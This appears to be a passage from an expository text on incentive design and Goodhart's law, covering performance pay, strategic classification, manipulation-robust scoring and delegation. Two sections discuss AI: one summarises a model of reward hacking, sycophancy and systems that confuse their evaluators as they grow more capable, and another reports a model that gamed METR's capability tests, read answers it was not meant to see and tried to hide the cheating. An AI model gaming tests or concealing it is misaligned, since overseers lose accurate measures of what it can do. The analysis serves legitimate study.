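Improving the measure helps more than adjusting the rate. If the centre changed the count so that careful calls no longer reduced it, g would be (1, 0) and the best bonus would recover half of the first best. If it instead kept the original count and added a customer survey whose score depends only on care, a rate of 1 on the count and 1.5 on the survey would lead staff to choose one unit each of quickness and care, which is the first best. This works only if staff can't game the survey, for instance by asking only happy callers to fill it in.

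The best rate is lower still if the count is noisy and staff dislike uncertain pay, because |g|² in the formula for b becomes |g|² + rσ². When rσ² is 1.25, the best rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the surplus from 0.1 to 0.05. Averaging the count over more months reduces the noise but not the distortion, which needs a different remedy.

### When fixed pay is the best answer

If f·g is zero, the best rate is zero, because effort that raises the measure adds nothing to the goal on balance. Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that pay should be fixed, but for a different reason, in an example about a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless if the contractor neglects these entirely. Pay aside, the contractor is indifferent between spending an hour on them and spending it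 on speed.

Suppose the contractor will willingly work ten hours a day for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. The homeowner can ask for six hours on speed and four on detail, and get them. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing early, however small, an hour on speed earns more than an hour on detail and takes no more effort. The contractor then spends every hour on speed, and the job is worth nothing. Fixed pay is therefore best even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

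The result is so sharp because it rests on strong assumptions. A contractor who takes some pride in the unmeasured work wouldn't abandon it for a tiny bonus. A contractor on a fixed fee is also indifferent among all ways of dividing the ten hours, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor chooses the one the homeowner prefers. This is the fourth premise of the argument for equilibrium reasoning, that agents settle where the designer expects.

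Holmstrom and Milgrom think the model explains why explicit bonuses are rarer than earlier theory predicted. They point to fast-food chains, where a franchisee typically keeps at least 90 per cent of sales, while the manager of a similar company-owned restaurant usually gets no explicit bonus on sales or profit. The franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, and so has a reason not to run it down for quick sales. A salaried manager has no such stake, so a strong sales bonus would risk damaging that value. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't test it, because franchisees and managers differ in other ways.

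An employer can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, and to pay a strong bonus only to the first. For example, a school could pay a basic-skills tutor by test results and an essay-writing teacher a fixed salary. Employers can also restrict what staff do on the side, which matters most when pay can't direct their attention.

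### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

International Child Support, a Dutch charity, offered prizes to primary school teachers in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) evaluated the programme in *Teacher Incentives*. Fifty schools, chosen at random from 100, took part. Teachers could win goods such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth 21 to 43 per cent of a typical month's salary, if their school's pupils did well or improved on the district's exams. Teachers at 24 of the 50 schools won prizes.

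The charity had anticipated some forms of gaming. If only the pupils who sat the exam had counted, schools could have raised their average by keeping weak pupils away. The formula therefore included everyone enrolled at the start and gave absent pupils a score of 15 in most subjects, lower than the score of about 25 they could expect from guessing. Pupils who joined later didn't count, so schools had no reason to recruit strong ones.

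By the second year, the participating schools scored 0.215 standard deviations higher on the prize formula than the other schools. About two thirds of this gain came from getting more enrolled pupils to sit the exam, which raised participation by 7 percentage points. In most subjects, a pupil who sat the exam and guessed counted for ten points more than one who was absent. The charity had also hoped to keep more children in school, but the dropout rate didn't change.

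Among pupils who sat the district exam, scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. On a separate exam that didn't affect the prizes and mostly had no multiple-choice questions, the estimated gain was close to zero. Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but pupils' reports showed no difference from the other schools. Exam preparation outside normal hours did increase. A year after the prizes ended, the gain in scores under the prize formula had disappeared.

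The teachers' behaviour was close to a best response to the formula. The safeguards seem to have worked, since schools didn't push weak pupils out and only one school was caught helping pupils cheat. But there is little sign that the programme achieved the broader learning it was meant to encourage. The estimates are imprecise, though, and Glewwe and colleagues can't rule out moderate gains in learning. The difference between the effects on the two exams is also not statistically significant.

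They also found no harm. Other results didn't fall, as they should have if exam preparation had displaced ordinary teaching. The prize formula looks more like the adjusted count in the call-centre example, which neither rewards nor penalises care, than the original count, which penalises it. A similar programme in India, which Glewwe and colleagues discuss, raised scores on unfamiliar kinds of questions and in subjects that didn't count towards teachers' bonuses. A bonus based on an incomplete measure can therefore be wasted without making anything worse, and sometimes the unmeasured work improves too.

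### Quantity and quality in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) found in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* that quality fell when workers were offered bonuses for quantity. Their experiment covered 126 workers at five firms in Fujian province who did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarm devices. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 per cent of it, and had no record of who had made a faulty item. The researchers hired inspectors to check everything secretly and trace each mistake to a worker. The workers didn't know an experiment was taking place.

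After a baseline round, each worker spent one round with a bonus and one without, in random order. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target and averaged roughly 40 per cent of base salary in one typical session. In the round without a bonus, workers got a letter encouraging them to work hard, to separate the effect of the money from the effect of receiving a letter.

The letter alone raised output by 9.4 per cent over the baseline. The bonus raised it by 25.6 per cent, about 16 percentage points more than the letter. The average defect rate, meaning mistakes made as a share of all possible mistakes, was 0.9 per cent in the baseline round, 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus.

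Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus increased defects by 72.4 per cent, much more than the rise in these averages. That figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly observations had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate. They report that the size of this number doesn't affect their results, but the plain averages are easier to interpret. Quality got worse by either measure, but output net of defects still rose. The researchers did not try to work out whether the bonus was profitable.

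The trade-off appeared only among workers whose normal pay was a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29 points more than the letter did and nearly doubled their defect rate. Among workers already on piece rates, the bonus raised output by only 3.7 points more than the letter did, with no statistically significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups worked at different firms and on different tasks.

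Bonuses also seem to harm quality less when managers can trace poor work to whoever did it. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories found no loss of quality from a quantity bonus on tasks whose quality managers could observe. Hong and colleagues also describe a study of academic referees whose journal paid them to return reports quickly. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors got slightly shorter. An employer may therefore be able to protect quality by recording who did what, without having to pay for quality.

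### Training an AI system on an incomplete score

An AI system trained to raise a score is in a similar position to the call-centre worker. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to such systems. Reward hacking is their subject, meaning gaming by an AI system of the score it is trained or tested on. They argue that it is a structural result of training on any finite evaluation, whatever the training method. Their argument starts from five axioms:

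1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
3. The system's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited budget of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. When a system can combine tools, every tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does at least a fixed share of the pairs of tools.

Each dimension has a true weight w, its value to the principal. If the evaluation covers the dimension, it also has a score weight r. The system behaves as if a covered dimension had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an uncovered one the weight (1 − λ)w. Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the score, rather than the principal's goal, drives the system's behaviour.

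Their main proposition, which uses the first four axioms, is that an uncovered dimension gets no more effort than in the first best, and usually less, and that the total value of the work is lower. If an uncovered dimension got more effort than in the first best, all the covered dimensions would too, because they have gained weight relative to it, and total effort would exceed the budget.

Wang and Huang then define a distortion index, the weight the system acts on divided by the true weight. Suppose an answer's accuracy, agreeableness and candour about uncertainty each have a true weight of 1, but the score does not measure candour. Let λ be 0.5, and let the quality of each dimension equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The effort spent on each dimension is then proportional to the square of the weight the system acts on.

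| Dimension | Score weight | Distortion index | Share of effort | First-best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.2 | 1.1 | 16% | 33% |
| Agreeableness | 4 | 2.5 | 81% | 33% |
| Candour | none | 0.5 | 3% | 33% |

The system spends most of its effort on being agreeable, which is how Wang and Huang explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear. The total value is about 15 per cent below the first best. The loss is smaller than one might expect from the effort shares because the first bit of effort on each dimension adds the most value.

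The example also shows that they are wrong to claim that a covered dimension gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. Accuracy has an index of 1.1 here but gets less than half of its first-best share, because the budget is fixed and agreeableness has a much higher index. If production is equally easy in all dimensions, the dimension with the highest index gets too much effort and the one with the lowest gets too little, whether or not their indices are above 1.

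Developers could still use the ranking, since they can often calculate how a reward model's score changes with each quality and could ask experts for the true weights. Wang and Huang propose doing this before a system is released, to find out where it is likely to go wrong. However, the ranking would omit any quality that nobody thought to list. Wang and Huang also leave testing the ranking's predictions to future work.

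Their result on tools uses the fifth axiom. Suppose every pair of tools interacts, and developers can afford to check five dimensions per tool. With 10 tools there are at least 55 dimensions, and developers can check 50, or at most about 91 per cent. With 100 tools there are at least 5,050, and they can check 500, or at most about 10 per cent. Coverage approaches zero as tools are added unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

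This result is about the number of dimensions and doesn't show how much value is at stake, since most of the 4,950 pairs may hardly matter. Wang and Huang also conclude that the distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a given share of uncovered dimensions. They cite their main proposition for this, but it proves only that some value is lost, not that the loss grows with the uncovered share.

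### A best response to a fixed score

In Wang and Huang's model, only the AI system makes a choice. The score weights are given, so what they call an equilibrium is the system's best response to one particular evaluation. The manager in the call-centre example chose a rate of 0.4 because of how staff would respond, but no developer in this model chooses the weights that way. The result therefore doesn't show how well a developer could do by choosing the score carefully.

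Adding that step gives a strange answer. If the developer in the example reduces both score weights towards zero, the system acts on weights of about 0.5 for all three dimensions, which is the right balance, and the value approaches the first best. The model leads to fixed pay, as in the contractor example, because the system always spends its whole budget and cares partly about the goal from the start, so rewarding the score adds nothing useful. In practice, a system learns to do the task well partly by training on a score, so a developer can't just remove it.

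The proposition also needs assumptions beyond the axioms. The second axiom requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality, so a single number satisfies it. If that number is proportional to the true value, with every dimension properly weighted, a system that raises the score also raises the true value, and nothing is distorted. In the call centre, a single score with g = (1, 1) would recover the entire first best, while the call count, also a single number, recovers a tenth of it.

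Distortion arises in Wang and Huang's model because they also assume that some dimensions have no effect on the score. They consider the objection that one overall score could cover everything, and reply that a single number lets the system improve in only one direction. That is true, but it does no harm if the direction is right. A narrower version of their practical warning still holds. No developer is likely to have a score exactly proportional to true value, and whatever the score leaves out will tend to get too little effort.

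Wang and Huang also offer two conjectures about systems that can weaken the evaluation itself, for example by producing work that is harder to check. The first is that a weak system will put all its effort into the task, since the first units of effort achieve a great deal. As the system becomes more capable, further effort on the task achieves less, and above some threshold it gains more by spending some effort on confusing the evaluator. The second is that just above this threshold, a more capable system could leave its principal worse off. Wang and Huang relate this to the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong. They have not proved either conjecture. Both rest on the assumption that evaluations cover the same amount or less as systems become more capable, which might not hold if evaluators improve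 too.

### Cheating on a capability test

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, could not reliably estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model gamed the tests. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the test software, extracted answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. It cheated more often than any other publicly available model METR had tested.

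| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have managed the task without cheating. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The standard method also depends on METR detecting the cheating,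 since any it missed would still count as success.

One would expect this behaviour from a system that learned to pass tests under a score that didn't penalise shortcuts enough. The results don't test Wang and Huang's theory, because they don't reveal what the training rewarded. The attempts to hide the cheating make the evaluation less accurate, so they resemble the kind of behaviour in Wang and Huang's conjectures, but results from one model can't establish that there is a threshold. To judge what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, METR used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

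## Scoring rules that allow for gaming in advance

A credit score or an admissions formula is meant to estimate a quality in applicants that the lender or college can't see directly, whereas performance pay is meant to change what people do. The designer finds features that correlated with that quality in past data and scores new applicants on them. But applicants who know which features count have a reason to change them, and when they do, the correlation weakens, much as Lucas found with economic forecasts. The designer can allow for this when choosing the scoring rule.

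### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game. In its opening example, children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could select pupils on that basis, but parents could then fill an attic with books nobody reads.

The designer, called Jury, publishes a classifier that labels each applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The applicant, called Contestant, has true features x and can present different features y at a cost of c(x, y). Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to Contestant. If the classifier would reject x, Contestant therefore presents the lowest-cost features that it would accept, provided they cost less than 2. Otherwise, Contestant presents x. Jury wants as many applicants as possible to get the label that their true features deserve. Jury commits to the classifier before Contestant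 chooses y, so the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Suppose children from homes with more than 100 books deserve a place at a school, and a place is worth the price of 50 books to any family. If the school requires 101 books, families with as few as 52 will buy the rest. If it requires 150, a family with 101 books will buy 49 more, but a family with 100 would have to buy 50, which isn't worth it. With the higher requirement, the school admits exactly the children who deserve a place. This requirement works like the reserve that Lovén and Tarkoma's principal sets above the break-even probability.

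In practice, Jury has only a sample of past applicants with their correct labels. The main guarantee of Hardt and colleagues applies when costs are separable, meaning that they have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

The price of extra books has this form because it depends only on the value of the books a family would show and the value of those it already has. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an algorithm that, with high probability, comes as close as Jury likes to the best accuracy any classifier could achieve against strategic applicants. The examples and computing time it needs grow only moderately as Jury demands more precision. This holds even when the correct rule is too complicated to learn efficiently from honest data, because applicants' moves blur its finer details.

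The guarantee compares the algorithm's rule with the best rule possible under gaming, which may still be poor. If books were free, every family could meet any bar, and the school's best rule would be to accept everyone or no one. The algorithm would find that rule and so meet the guarantee, but the school would learn nothing about the children. Jury also has to know the costs of gaming. For general cost functions, even those that behave like ordinary distances, getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard.

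Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard it is for spammers to change a message. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimate was substantially wrong.

### How much weight to put on data that people can manipulate

The school's bar sorts perfectly because every family can afford the same number of extra books. When some people are better at gaming than others, a high score may reflect quality or skill at gaming. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies how much a designer should rely on the data in that case.

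Let x be the quality the designer wants to know, with mean 0 and variance 1. Applicants show z = x + bγ, where b is the weight the score puts on z, and γ is a person's ability to game. γ is independent of x and also has mean 0 and variance 1. It measures only differences between people, because the designer could subtract any gaming that everyone did equally. The score is bz, which misses x by (b − 1)x + b²γ, so the average squared error is

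(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving the data too little weight. The second is the loss from gaming, which rises steeply with the weight because a larger weight both encourages gaming and increases its effect.

Before the score exists, nobody has a reason to game it and z equals x, so fitting the score to past data gives a weight of 1. Once people respond to the score, that weight produces an error of 1, which is no better than giving everyone a score of 0.

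The designer could then retrain, meaning fit the score again to the new data. When people respond to a weight of b, the weight that best predicts x from what they show is 1/(1 + b²).

| Stage | Weight in use | Error after people respond | Best weight for the resulting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to past data | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| After 1 retraining | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.80 |
| After 2 | 0.80 | 0.450 | 0.61 |
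| After 3 | 0.61 | 0.291 | 0.73 |
| After 4 | 0.73 | 0.356 | 0.65 |
| Where retraining settles | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| Best weight to commit to | 0.59 | 0.289 | 0.74 |

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced names for the last two rows. A rule is performatively stable if it best fits the data that people produce in response to it, as the weight 0.68 does here. It is performatively optimal if no other rule has a smaller error once people have responded, as with 0.59. The designer chooses the stable weight in a Nash equilibrium and the optimal weight in the Stackelberg equilibrium. A designer who looks only for a stable rule can therefore settle on one with a larger error than necessary.

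Frankel and Kartik prove that the designer's optimal weight is below every positive stable weight. They explain that at the stable weight of 0.68, the score already fits the data as well as possible, so reducing the weight slightly hardly worsens the fit. The reduction also discourages gaming, which makes the data more informative, and at first this gain is much larger than the loss in fit.

The designer has to commit to using less of the data than looks sensible afterwards. With a weight of 0.59, the data people produce would justify raising it to 0.74. If the designer switched before anyone could react, the error would fall from 0.289 to 0.258, but once people responded to the new weight, it would rise to about 0.37. In the table, the third retraining gives a weight of 0.61, which is almost optimal, but the fourth moves away from it because the new data seem to justify a higher weight.

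Commitment reduces the error by only 9 per cent here, and the strong claim fails because 0.289 is still far from zero. The gain can be much larger. Frankel and Kartik show that when the best applicants are the worst at gaming, the optimal rule can be almost perfect while the stable one is barely better than ignoring the data.

Retraining may also never settle on a single weight. If people responded three times as strongly, so that z = x + 3bγ, the weight would end up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13, with errors of about 5.2 and 0.76. Committing to a weight of one third would give an error of 0.56.

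A lender in a competitive market may be unable to commit to underusing credit data, because a rival that uses the data fully can make better loans. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competition to lead to the stable weight. They suggest that a government might improve on it by making every lender rely less on data that borrowers can manipulate.

### Correcting for manipulation when its cost is known

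Charles Goodhart returned to the problem almost fifty years after his remark in Sydney. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, assume that a statistician has honest data from the past and knows what it costs people to manipulate each variable, and that these costs are the same for everyone. They propose the following procedure:

1. Take a candidate set of weights for the prediction formula.
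2. Work out how each person in the past data would have manipulated the variables under those weights, and change the data accordingly.
3. Measure how well the candidate predicts the true outcomes from the changed data, and choose the weights that do best.

Suppose a formula fitted to honest data gives a variable a weight of 2, and raising the variable by *a* costs a person 2*a*². The person gains 2*a* in predicted outcome, so the best response is to raise the variable by 0.5. Everyone does the same, and every prediction rises by 1. The statistician can correct this by subtracting 1 from the formula's constant, without changing the weight.

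When people with larger true values can manipulate at lower cost, the weight on the reported value has to change. Suppose it costs a person whose true value is x an amount 2a²/x to raise it by a, as it might for a company inflating its reported sales. Manipulation is then proportional to the true value. If the weight is lowered from 2 to about 1.46, everyone inflates by about 37 per cent, so 1.46 times the inflated figure equals 2 times the true one. In some other cases, the equation for the corrected weight has no solution.

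After the correction, predictions are as accurate as they would be without manipulation, but people still manipulate. In the example with a constant correction, each person pays 0.5 to raise the variable and gets the same prediction as they would without gaming. Anyone who stopped alone would save 0.5 but lose 1, because the statistician would still subtract 1. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium.

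A statistician who cares only about accuracy has no reason to reduce this waste. Modern prediction methods often penalise large weights to avoid fitting noise, and smaller weights also discourage manipulation. Hennessy and Goodhart show that someone who also counted people's manipulation costs would choose a heavier penalty than the statistician. Averaging two models can also help. If one model gives income a weight of 2, the other gives savings a weight of 2, and both are equally costly to manipulate, the average gives each a weight of 1. Each person's spending on manipulation then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because the cost rises with the square of the amount of manipulation.

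This correction is complete only if everyone is equally able to game the score. If gaming ability varies, as it does in Frankel and Kartik's model, the designer can allow for the average amount of gaming but can't tell who has gamed more than average.

### A test with phone users in Kenya

A designer who doesn't know the costs of manipulation has to measure them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured them in Kenya, where lenders' apps score borrowers by how they use their phones. At the time, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding.

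The researchers first compared their method with retraining in a simulation they had chosen to show how standard methods can fail. An ordinary prediction rule had an average squared error of 0.27 on honest data and almost 4,000 once people responded to it. Retraining on all the data so far reduced the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, and to 1.96 after a thousand rounds. Retraining on only the latest round never settled. Their rule, which allowed for manipulation from the start, had an error of 1.94 immediately. When the cost estimates it used were twice too high and left out links between behaviours, its error was still only 10.8.

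The researchers built an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Nairobi used their phones, including their calls, texts and apps. Regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead. In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app offered randomly chosen payments for particular actions, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts that week. An extra cent for each person they called during working hours increased that number by only about half a person.

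Björkegren and colleagues used these responses to estimate how hard it was for people to change each behaviour. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight randomly varied the payment rule and how much participants knew about it, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), a later version of the study. Payments followed either an ordinary rule or one that accounted for manipulation. Some participants knew only what the app was meant to guess, while others saw the exact formula and could use sliders to calculate what different behaviour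 would earn.

In the 2020 version, publishing the formula made the ordinary rules' predictions 23 per cent worse on average, but it made the predictions of the rules that allowed for manipulation only about 8 per cent worse.

The 2026 appendix also gives errors that the researchers' model of behaviour predicts for updated versions of the rules. For the rule that estimates income, the typical payment error is as follows.

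| How the designer chose the rule | Formula secret | Formula published |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Allowing for costs measured in the experiment | $3.58 | $3.59 |
| Allowing for costs estimated from a survey | $3.58 | $3.64 |

The ordinary rule is very slightly better than the one that allows for gaming while it stays secret, but clearly worse once people know it. Asking people hypothetical questions about manipulation gave about four fifths of the benefit of measuring it, which would make the method much cheaper to use. The differences were negligible for guessing intelligence. These are predictions from the model, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of actual behaviour.

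Phone use was also a poor guide to the qualities the app was meant to estimate. Simple rules based on three behaviours explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in income and less than half a per cent of the variation in intelligence scores. The experiment supports the claim that allowing for manipulation makes a rule more robust, but it doesn't show that such a rule can pick out high earners. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) also points out that people who had not seen the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

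### Honest applicants and real improvement

A rule can be accurate and still burden people who deserve a good result. When the school asks for 150 books, a family with 101 has to buy 49 unwanted books to get the place its child deserves. If the family doesn't know that others buy extra books, or refuses to do so itself, the child loses the place. The burden also depends on wealth. Suppose each extra book costs a poorer family twice as much relative to the value of a place. Such a family will buy fewer than 25 books, so the school rejects deserving children from poorer homes with 101 to 125 books.

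Jury's objective counts the rejected children as errors but ignores what the successful families spend. Björkegren and colleagues show how to include manipulation costs in the designer's objective, but note that a private firm may be content with a rule under which everyone wastes effort on gaming. Frankel and Kartik's designer, like Jury, ignores these costs but happens to reduce them. If the cost of gaming rises with the square of the change people make, lowering the weight from the stable 0.68 to the optimal 0.59 cuts that cost by about a quarter. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, rules that are optimal against perfectly strategic people can do great harm to others when people behave differently.

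All these models treat a change in the data as pure gaming. Some changes are real improvements, as when a pupil studies for an exam and learns the subject. Suppose that in the example with the weight b, a share s of each person's response is real, so that true quality becomes x + sbγ. The error is then

(1 − b)² + b²(b − s)².

If s is 0, the best weight is 0.59, as before. If half of the response is real, the best weight rises to about 0.78 and the error falls to about 0.10. If all of it is real, a weight of 1 predicts perfectly, so the designer who ignored people's responses chose the right rule.

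The designer therefore has to know which actions cause which outcomes, as well as how much people will change their behavior. Buying books and reading them to a child both increase the number of books at home, and the count doesn't distinguish them. A designer who wants to encourage people to improve, rather than just identify the best of them, may also prefer a higher weight than the most accurate one. That choice again involves the fifth premise, that the designer's stated objective is the real goal.

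Even pure gaming can be informative. Björkegren and colleagues point out that if the people a lender wants to find are also better at changing a behaviour, manipulation makes them stand out more. The lender may then want to use that behaviour in its score because people can manipulate it.

### Hidden and random tests for AI systems

Developers of AI models compete for high scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), ask how an evaluator should design a benchmark without knowing every task that matters to society. The problem they study arises even if no test questions leak, because a developer who knows that a benchmark covers only English has little reason to improve a model's Swahili.

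In their setup, the evaluator announces how it will score models, the developer chooses the model with the highest expected score, and society benefits from that model's performance on all relevant tasks. They prove that if the evaluator doesn't know every task, no fixed, published test can guarantee the best result for society. Whatever the test contains, an omitted task could matter so much that the highest-scoring model isn't the best one for society. This is a worst-case result, since a fixed test would do no harm if the omitted skills improved along with the tested ones.

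An alternative is to keep the list of tasks secret and score each model on one task chosen from it at random. The developer then does best by preparing for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks that task is to appear.

Suppose four skills matter equally, but the evaluator can test only two. The developer has limited capacity, so the squares of the four skill levels can add up to at most 1.

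| What the developer expects | Level of each testable skill | Level of each other skill | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two testable skills | 0.71 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 40% for each testable skill, 10% for each other | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All four equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row shows the best possible result for society. More generally, Truong and colleagues show that the loss is at most proportional to the distance between the developer's expectations and the tasks' true importance.

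However, the evaluator in this example can't test the last two skills, and the developer works on them only because it wrongly believes they might be on the test. A developer who knew what the evaluator could test would go back to the first row, whether or not the list was secret. Randomness broadens the developer's effort only if the developer knows about tasks that the evaluator doesn't and overestimates what the evaluator knows.

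Repeated testing tends to correct that mistake. A score based on one task is very noisy, so an evaluator would prefer to average over several. But the developer sees the tasks after each round and learns what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting loss, which is proportional to

m/(m + N),

where m is the number of tasks the developer has seen and N is the number of relevant tasks. If there are 400 relevant tasks and the evaluator uses 4 in each round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds. If it uses 32, that takes 13 rounds.

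To prevent this, the evaluator has to keep finding tasks it has missed, for instance from users' reports of failures or from reviews of which languages and skills its tasks cover. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind isn't enough. The faster the evaluator adds these missing tasks, the more tasks it can safely reveal in each round.

Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark for language models. They used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions to identify eight underlying skills. From a pool of 400 tasks, the simulated evaluator could use only the 90 that required none of a particular four of those skills. Under hidden random testing, a simulated developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on came close to the best result for society. Under a fixed, published test, the result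 stayed well below that, however many of the available tasks the evaluator used. The advantage of hidden testing was smaller when the developer knew about fewer skills.

Truong and colleagues also simulated 200 rounds of testing. When the evaluator never corrected its gaps, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which they think describes many current benchmarks. The skills in this simulation come from real test results, but the developers' behaviour follows from the model's assumptions, so the results don't show how actual companies would respond.

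Hidden tests also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't easily check a secret benchmark for errors or bias, and Hardt and colleagues warn that secrets about scoring rules tend to leak. Evaluators also have to prepare new tasks for use after finding them. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a public benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. They also assume in their model that a higher score on a task always reflects real skill at it. Even if the list of tasks were secret, an AI model could still exploit flaws in the test software, as METR found GPT-5.6 Sol doing.

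## Delegation: limiting choices and choosing objectives

Bonuses and scoring rules work only if the principal can measure something related to the goal. Often it can't, even afterwards, and the agent knows far more about the decision. The principal may then do best to let the agent decide within limits. For example, a company that can't tell how much a project should cost can still cap what it will pay. A principal can sometimes also choose what the agent wants, by hiring someone with particular priorities or writing a contract that creates them, and the best agent doesn't always share the principal's goal.

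### The best limit on a biased agent

Suppose a manager decides how much to spend on a project. The right amount in millions, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The manager knows θ but head office doesn't. She always wants to spend b more than the right amount, perhaps because large projects bring prestige. Head office's loss is the squared difference between actual spending and θ, and the manager's is the squared difference between actual spending and θ + b. Her pay doesn't depend on what she spends or on how the project turns out.

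If head office sets the amount itself without knowing θ, its best choice is 0.5, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it leaves the decision to the manager, she spends θ + b, and the loss is b². With b = 0.2, the loss is 0.040, so head office does better by delegating even though the manager always overspends.

A spending cap does better still. With a cap of c, the manager spends θ + b if the cap allows it, and c otherwise. Changing the cap slightly affects only the cases in which it binds, where θ lies between c − b and 1. She spends c in all of these cases, so head office wants c to equal the average right amount in them:

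c = (1 + c − b)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

With b = 0.2, the cap is 0.8. When θ is below 0.6, the manager overspends by 0.2. When θ is higher, she spends 0.8, which can be too much or too little by up to 0.2. The expected loss is

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3,

or about 0.029.

Head office could also ask for the manager's advice and make the decision itself, an arrangement Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982. The manager can't convey an exact figure, because head office would subtract 0.2 from an honest request for θ + 0.2, and she would respond by asking for more. In the most informative equilibrium, she says only whether θ is above or below 0.1. Head office spends 0.05 if she says below and 0.55 if she says above. When θ is exactly 0.1, she would like to spend 0.3, which is halfway between these amounts, so both answers are equally good for her. The expected loss is 0.061.

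| Arrangement | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office fixes the amount | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The manager only advises | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| The manager has full discretion | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| The manager decides under a cap of 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

At b = 0.3, the manager's advice is worthless and full discretion is worse than none, but a cap still removes about a third of the loss. Some discretion remains useful until b reaches 0.5.

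*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal should hand over control rather than take advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. But *Accept or Reject* finds that advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the choice is simply whether to approve a project and the principal has no information of its own. Delegation can also affect what the agent learns. In the model in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016), an expert with full control gathers only information that serves the expert's own interests, while one who has to persuade the decision-maker also gathers information that the decision-maker needs.

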